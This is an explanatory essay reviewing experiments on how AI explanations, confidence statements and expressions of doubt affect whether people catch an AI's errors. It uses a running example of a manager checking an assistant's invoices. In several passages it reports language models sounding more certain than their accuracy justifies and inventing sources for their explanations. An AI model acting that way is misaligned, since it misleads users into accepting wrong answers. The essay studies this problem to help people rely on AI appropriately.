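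Another is correcting the system. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model reported that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11.

The model made the mistake because the two values were named "max" and "min", which suggested an upper and a lower limit. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. When a comment explained what each value does, the model still made the mistake about 73 percent of the time. An explanation that the model had misunderstood the formula would have sounded reasonable, but it would have led a programmer to add such a comment instead of renaming the values.

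Faithfulness also matters for assigning responsibility. Suppose several regular customers never receive an invitation to the Leeds opening, and the assistant explains that it left them out because they were in the complaints log. The manager will probably blame the colleague who keeps the log. But the assistant may have dropped them for another reason, such as a mistake in how it compares names, and then the fault lies with whoever built or set it up. She can check by removing those customers from a copy of the log and running the assistant on it several times, without sending any invitations. If it still leaves them out, it would have done so whatever her colleague had written.

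## When an explanation helps a person catch an error

The manager usually has only one output and one explanation to go on when she decides whether to accept an answer, because she can't rerun her assistant on altered data every time. In experiments on decisions like this, explanations have made little difference on average, but they have helped a good deal in some experiments and done harm in others. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether people could use the explanation to check the answer.

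### Little benefit on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If only performance on the task mattered, it would on average have been better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever was better.

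Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well human-AI combinations performed between experiments with explanations and experiments without them, and they suggest that researchers focus less on explanations. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

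In one set of experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues' review, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone were right 55 percent of the time on the hotel reviews and 81 percent on the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69 percent on the hotel reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 percent on the birds, better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

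Comparing experiments that provided explanations with experiments that didn't is a crude test, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had already made a more direct comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which combined 11 results from experiments where one group saw only an AI's predictions and another also saw explanations. Across 999 observations, the groups with explanations did better by 0.07 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

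The average effect was near zero, but individual results varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations may still matter in some cases. The experiments in both reviews predate today's language models. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the larger review, links explanations to better results where participants also received outcome feedback.

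The experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) has become the typical design. In earlier studies, explanations had improved results only when the AI was better than both the person and the team, so people might have gained simply by agreeing with it more. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants, who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. People working with the AI did better than either did alone (complementary performance), but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

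Explanations can also make people rely more on a wrong score. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores. Three of the scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 percent too low. Explanations made little difference to how people used the accurate scores, but when the scores were wrong, people who saw explanations gave ratings closer to them. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an explanation could have directed people to the part of the CV that the algorithm had misjudged.

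### Explanations that let people check the answer

To account for these results, Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the AI draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

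Some famous problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. When an explanation makes an AI's answer similarly quick to check, a person can benefit from the AI even if it is less accurate than she is. She accepts its right answers after a quick check and solves the problem herself only when the AI gets it wrong.

The explanation has to address the question, though. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the person knows this path fails, but the maze may have another that works. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, she learns very little from a path to one of them. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would.

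Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed show people which words or factors influenced the AI, which is different from helping them check its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation looks sensible because the highlighted words are positive, and a person has to read the rest of the review to notice the mistake. Now suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm. This explanation is also a highlighted passage, but here the passage is enough to check the AI's answer.

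Spotting a bad reason may not help much either. The AI's answer can be right even when its reason is wrong, so a person who rejects the answer because of the reason may be making a mistake. Even if she realises this, she still has to work out the answer herself. Some answers cannot be verified at the time of the decision. For example, nobody can confirm that a defendant will reoffend by reading his file more carefully, because whether he does depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

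To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not enable verification and people did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanations did enable verification and people achieved complementary performance. These five covered trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. In the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, people achieved complementary performance even though the explanations did not enable verification. But they also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

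No result on the list clearly contradicts the theory. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification, and the boundary isn't always obvious. They counted written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law-school logic questions. Experiments that vary how easy an explanation is to check are better evidence.

If the theory is right, faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision, as Fok and Weld point out. The path the AI draws must be valid, but the AI need not have followed it to find the exit. A complete list of a model's numerical weights could be perfectly faithful but useless for checking an answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. This fits the case of the angry emails, where the manager needed the true cause to predict which emails the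 assistant would miss.

Even when an explanation doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning accurately, its claims about the world must be true. A reader can see when a path through a maze crosses a wall, but a language model can invent a sentence and attribute it to an encyclopedia. The reader will discover this only if she opens the encyclopedia, so checking the explanation takes more effort than it seems to.

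### What a check costs

A person who could check an answer may still have good reason not to. In money terms, checking pays when

*error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > checking cost*

Suppose the manager's assistant prepares invoices from customers' contracts, and a wrong invoice costs the company £400. She can compare an invoice with the contract, which takes £10 worth of her time and catches 80 percent of errors. Checking a wrong invoice therefore saves £320 on average, so checking is worthwhile only if more than about 3.1 percent of invoices are wrong (£10 ÷ £320).

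Now suppose the assistant shows the relevant clause of the contract next to each price. If this reduces the cost of a check to £2 and she still catches 80 percent of errors, checking is worth the cost when the error rate is above about 0.6 percent. If the assistant gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, checking is worthwhile with the clause but not without it. She will then catch errors she used to miss, even though her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

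An explanation can also make checking less worthwhile. Suppose the assistant instead writes a fluent paragraph about why the price is right, which also takes £2 worth of time to read but reveals only 20 percent of errors. Reading it is worthwhile only if more than 2.5 percent of invoices are wrong, so at 2 percent it is not. Good paragraphs might also convince her that only 0.5 percent of invoices are wrong. She would then expect a check against the clause to save only £1.60 on average, so she would skip it even at a cost of £2. Something like this could explain why Bansal and colleagues' participants accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

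In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, though they rarely calculate it explicitly. They think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to check an AI's reasoning about it could answer the question herself with little extra work.

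Five experiments with a total of 731 people tested this idea. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly reduce overreliance. On large, 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were right more often. Comparing the effort required with and without the path predicts this result. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort, but solving a large one takes much longer than following a line through it.

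In the next experiment, people saw the same path in words, as a list such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, on both medium and large mazes, and did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer. The written path contained all the information they needed to catch an error, but they had to trace it through the maze one step at a time. Explanations from language models may have the same problem, since most of them are in words.

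Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward for a correct answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents than when it was one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand. These results are evidence against the view that people overrely on AI simply because they can't check it or never bother to.

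When the researchers made errors as obvious as they could, overreliance disappeared. Fifteen people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. This suggests that people reject errors they can see, but the group was very small, and a real system that knew where its path had gone wrong could have looked for another one.

In all of the maze experiments, every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, which made it easier for explanations to help. A language model can give a wrong answer with an argument that has no visible error. The experiments show that people will use an easy and reliable check if they have one, but not how often a language model's explanation provides one.

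### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Later experiments by Cohen and colleagues come closer to everyday use, because the explanations came from real language models. In one type of task, students had to choose the piece missing from a grid of shapes. In the first experiment with these puzzles, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues then gave ten difficult puzzles of this kind to 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten. One of these four groups saw only the answer. Each of the other three also saw either a language model's written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the probability the AI gave each option. Students who worked alone were right 24.6 percent of the time. The groups with AI help averaged between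 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among them.

Students who read the explanations recovered from only 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw the probabilities. The overall comparison of recovery rates just missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance (p = .055). With 20 students per group, the study provides weak evidence that the explanations did harm, but it is too small to rule harm out.

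The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test that Bansal and colleagues had also used. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten of these questions with an AI that got six of them right.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
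| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations led students to accept more right answers and recover from more wrong ones. These students were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. Each group had 80 chances to recover from an error. Students who saw the explanations recovered 38 times, compared with 22 for those who saw only the answer, but they still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Recovery rates also differed significantly across the four groups, although the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two may be a mistake.

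The difference between the tasks fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a student has to translate the words back into shapes, as if following "left, up, right, up" through a maze. A logic question is already in words, so she can compare each stated reason directly with the text.

Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the difference, but their experiments can't isolate it because the two tasks also used different AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to supply the counts. Its explanations may have been less useful because it was worse at the task.

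The result for the expert-written explanations is harder to account for. They were also in words and concerned the same kind of question, but students who read them were right 17 percentage points less often than those who read the language model's. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the explanations of correct answers were condensed from a test-preparation guide to at most two sentences. ChatGPT-5 was told to write a sentence or two about each of the four options. If this let students compare the options, the explanation would work like a drawing of the shortest path to each exit of a maze. This is a guess, because nobody measured how easily students could check either kind of explanation.

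The result also complicates Fok and Weld's list, which includes written reasons for law-school questions among the explanations that don't enable verification. That may have been true of the reasons Bansal and colleagues used, but it can't be true of all written reasons for these questions if a different set helps people catch more errors.

### Evidence next to the answer

A person can also check an answer directly against evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Show me the evidence*, using 208 participants and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, true or false, and how certain the AI was. They could also open two documents the AI had used. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's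 certainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Overall, people used its verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly change either figure. The figures were 76.1 and 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict, and 72.8 and 35.5 percent with no explanation.

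Explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83 percent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one. Some participants used the explanations as summaries, and others noticed errors in the AI's logic by reading them. The explanations may have saved people some reading without making their decisions noticeably worse, but that benefit depends on what the summary includes. If an assistant summarises a contract and leaves out the clause about late delivery, the manager would save time but could miss the clause.

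Warren and colleagues can't tell how much the documents improved people's decisions, because every group had access to them. But all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked. A likely reason is that the documents opened on the same page, which made checking easy. It may also have helped that participants had been asked to assess the AI and had up to five minutes for each claim.

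People can also trust evidence too easily. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that participants would judge the contents, and told them to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge the quality of the sources, often by looking for statistics. They found a document full of numbers more credible, even though the numbers didn't show where it came from.

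Evidence is especially easy to check when it is part of the question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents and played 24 matches. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two of the agents, with explanations and confidence scores. They could then keep their answer, take one of the agents' answers or think of a new one. Their first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 percent. If they had always picked a right answer from the agents when there was one, they would have been right 77.6 percent of the time.

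When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, the players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often. In one case, an agent agreed with the players' answer with 95 percent confidence, while another disagreed with 80 percent confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the question's text, and switched to that agent's answer, which was right. They could check the citation against the question, and they knew enough about trivia to judge whether the clue fitted.

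The 12 percent figure is a correlation, because Gor and colleagues did not randomly assign explanations to questions. Agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways, or may have cited them more often on easy questions. From recordings of the matches, the researchers judged that an explanation was the main reason for only 4.4 percent of teams' decisions, compared with 35 percent for their own knowledge and 54.8 percent for agreement among the AIs.

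Agreement is easy to check, but it can mislead. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Quotations can also mislead. Players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations, but the best signs that an agent was right were that it understood the question and reasoned coherently. Of the 57 features of explanations the researchers examined, only grounding in evidence ranked in the top six both for predicting whether an agent was right and for predicting whether players chose its answer.

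Many AI users lack the players' knowledge. Someone who asks about tax law may see the relevant rule next to the answer and still be unable to tell whether it applies to her. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems, which they consider more promising than explaining opaque systems to users after the fact. Such tests could give the manager a reliable error rate for the invoices. If it were below 0.6 percent, she could reasonably stop checking, even with the clause in front of her. If it were 2 percent, she would know that checking was worth her time, but she would still need the clause to find which invoices were wrong.

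## How a system's expressions of doubt change reliance

If 2 percent of the assistant's invoices are wrong, the assistant could help the manager find them by stating how likely each invoice is to be right. The contract clause beside each price makes an invoice quicker to check, and these estimates would help her choose which invoices to check. How much they help depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: how often the assistant is right, how confident it says it is, and how confident she becomes. For example, an assistant could be right 80 percent of the time, sound certain every time, and leave her 95 percent sure that each invoice is right.

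### Calibration and discrimination

A system's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. For example, a calibrated system is right on 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. Suppose three assistants each judge 100 difficult pairs of customer records, and each gets 80 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
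|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 98% | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| B | 62% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| C | 99% | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| C | 90% | 50 | 31 | 62% |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the manager no reason to check one pair rather than another. B is calibrated too, and if she checks the 50 pairs it rated at 62 percent, she will look at 19 of its 20 mistakes. B therefore has better discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. C separates its answers as well as B does, but it is overconfident about the doubtful half. Because it states 90 percent confidence in those answers, she might accept them all without checking.

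Researchers often measure discrimination by the "area under the curve", or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A scores 0.5, while B and C both score 0.78. A common measure of calibration is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. This gap is zero for A and B, and 14.5 percentage points for C.

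Even with discrimination of 0.78, the manager has to choose between fewer errors and more right answers. If B withheld the answers it gave with 62 percent confidence, its error rate would fall from 20 to 2 percent, but the manager would lose 31 right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent.

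### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers internally, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the text conveys this internal confidence to readers. The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

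The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. The explanations conveyed very little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

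The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People became more confident as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". They also became more confident as explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the wording independently of the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" often came with an answer in which the model had low confidence.

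To estimate the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the responses to explanations that happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than with ordinary explanations. This is promising, but it only simulates such a system after the fact, and no participant used one long enough to learn that its expressions of doubt were worth heeding.

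It is less clear why the ordinary explanations sound so sure. One possible cause is training on human preferences, which may also explain why models rarely answer without giving reasons. Another is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Before their experiment on explanations and sources, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested in *I'm Not Sure, But…* whether a few words of doubt change how much people rely on an AI's answers. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For one of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such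 as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubts | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubts | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubts | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

(The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two.)

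First-person doubts significantly raised overall accuracy, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubts had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Participants who read first-person doubts were more likely to attribute them to the AI's own limitations, while those who read impersonal doubts more often blamed the question or conflicting information. First-person doubts also made people less willing to use the system in future.

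The result is odd because the expressions of doubt contained no information. The researchers attached them at random to right and wrong answers. The doubts probably helped by making people check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others. More checking was bound to help here, because the AI was right only half the time and people without it did better than any group that had it. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time, people who respond to random doubts by checking will mostly be checking right answers.

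Microsoft has since listed first-person expressions of doubt in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Where the doubt appears

A long answer can be reliable in some parts and unreliable in others, so a single expression of doubt at the start may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions, again with an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. A fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded in red.

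Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent. Agreement rose from 82.7 to 88.6 percent when the AI was right and from 51.7 to 57.3 percent when it was wrong, so people trusted the AI more whether or not it was right. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. Another is that the shading showed each word's probability, which is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. A model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" when either word would be correct, or assign a high probability to a false date.

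The other two displays did not change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram. People who saw the diagram also checked other sources less. They opened the AI's links on 31.8 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent without any uncertainty display, and searched the web on 24.7 percent, compared with 34.2 percent. One explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study also opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

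None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect this was because the questions were too hard and the AI's uncertainty estimates were overconfident. Besides showing doubt in different places, the displays each used a different graphic and a different way of estimating uncertainty, and only the diagram laid out arguments on both sides. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs but can't show that location alone caused the differences.

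### When the stated confidence is misleading

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stated confidence is wrong. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten. Each piece of advice came with high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the confidence matched the advice, so it was high when the advice was right or low when it was wrong. On seven it was reversed, and on five it was medium.

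Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the system's confidence matched whether its advice was right, but by only 2 points where it didn't. People whose first answer was wrong usually switched when correct advice came with high confidence, but usually kept their answer when it came with low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of puzzles "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, because a calibrated system would sometimes be wrong at high confidence. Every participant saw both sets mixed, so nobody worked with a consistently reliable or unreliable system. The 18-point difference shows how strongly people follow stated confidence, but it is a poor estimate of how much a better-calibrated system would help them. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful, and the confidence itself affected their ratings more than whether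 it was deserved.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer there.

#### Overconfident wording in five languages

Language models can easily sound more certain than their accuracy justifies. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and express how sure they were. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong about 15 percent of the time, ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. It got about 22 percent of all the questions wrong, so its certainty was some indication that an answer was right. Two Llama models were wrong in 39 and 49 percent of their strongly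 worded answers, and were about as accurate when they sounded unsure.

The models roughly followed the customs of each language. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59 percent of its Japanese answers, and strong ones in 80 percent of its Mandarin answers. The hedging in Japanese may not protect users from overreliance, however. When bilingual participants chose between relying on an answer and looking it up themselves, they were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English, perhaps because a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt when everyone hedges out of habit.

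Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers that express strong certainty. People may therefore rely more on an instruction-following system whose answers never include a statement of confidence than on one whose answers express certainty.

#### What "very likely" is worth

Even a sincere phrase can mislead if readers attach a different probability to it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people assign to 115 such phrases from earlier studies. They then worked out what value each phrase would need in order to best predict whether a model's answers were right. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions:

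| Phrase | People's value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The last column shows how well each phrase went with right answers, not what GPT-4o takes the phrase to mean. The individual values are probably unreliable, because the researchers fitted them to only 300 questions per dataset and a value of zero for "likely" is hard to believe. Their order is still a reason for caution, since people take "very likely" as a stronger endorsement than "I think", but it was apparently a weaker sign that GPT-4o's answer was right.

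The ordinary meanings of expressions of doubt help somewhat in predicting whether a model's answers are right. When Duan and colleagues used the values people assign to these expressions to predict which answers were right, they did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

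People also disagree about what "possible" means. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), they use and understand it to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. They read it as a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, but the same survey found calibration errors of up to 44 percent in five commercial models.

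### Warnings given in advance

A system can also disclose its limits once, before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, using an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Some participants saw no examples in their introduction, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then judged the AI's predictions for 15 lesions.

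The warning slightly changed how people judged individual predictions, mainly compared with the group that had seen no examples. It had no clear effect on their general trust in the system after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. On average, the introductions explained about 3 percent of the variation in how closely people's case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the set of lesions they saw, one of five, explained about 31 percent.

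Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they are told in advance. That may be right, but part of the difference comes simply from how accurate the AI was on each set of cases. If everyone estimates that the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and it is actually right on 60 percent of one set and 90 percent of another, the second group's estimates will be twice as far off, even if nobody noticed anything about the cases. Which set people saw explained only about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

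### Why a correct probability can fail

Perfectly calibrated probabilities may not improve decisions, even when readers understand them, because readers often have no better alternative. Suppose an assistant answers a question with four options and gives its answer a 40 percent chance of being right. If a manager knows nothing about the subject, each of the other three options has about a 20 percent chance, so she should still choose the assistant's answer. Knowing that the answer is doubtful helps only if she can look it up, ask someone or put off the decision.

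Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study chose the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82 percent of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them recognise doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' students did no better on logic questions when they saw the AI's probabilities. By contrast, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search for the answers to medical questions, so an expression of doubt gave them a reason to search.

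Readers may also ignore a probability because they don't believe it is about the answer in front of them. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid liability, or because its makers had told it not to give medical advice. Someone who thinks this has little reason to treat an answer that expresses doubt differently from any other.

The opposite mistake is to take the display of doubt itself as a sign of competence. One participant suggested that the AI expressed doubt to seem more human and thoughtful. A system that shades its uncertain words or gives a number for every argument can seem to have checked its answers already, which may be why people agreed more with the shaded text and looked less beyond the diagram. Exact figures can add to this impression. An invoice marked "87.3 percent" looks carefully measured, even if the assistant produced the number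 the same way as the rest of its text.

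## When the explanation comes, and what people learn from outcomes

The assistant can show the manager a price and the contract clause behind it as soon as she opens an invoice, after she has worked out the price herself, or only when she clicks a button. She may use the same explanation differently depending on when she sees it. If she later finds out which invoices were wrong, she can also learn which of the assistant's reasons to doubt. Without that feedback, even a good explanation may teach her very little.

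### Making people think before they accept

People who see an answer before thinking about the question tend to stay close to that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the assistant proposes a price of £480, and the contract contains both a standard rate and a discount for large orders. A manager who sees the £480 first may look for the rate that produces it and stop reading once she finds that rate. If she starts with the contract, she is more likely to notice the discount.

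Telling people to be careful may do little about this. In Skitka's flight experiments, displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) instead changed what people had to do before they could accept an answer. They took this approach, called cognitive forcing, from medicine, where a checklist or a "time-out" can interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement.

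For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and pick a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar the flavours were. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people made a first decision before seeing them, saw them only if they clicked a button, or waited 30 seconds for them. The AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of meals. In the remaining meals it missed that ingredient, though people could still see it in the picture.

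| Design | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation straight away | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, and this loss on three quarters of the meals roughly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the rest. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

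Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Their evidence is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps partly because noticing errors gave them a reason to trust it less. Average trust and liking ratings were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences could be due to chance, though people did find the forcing designs more complex.

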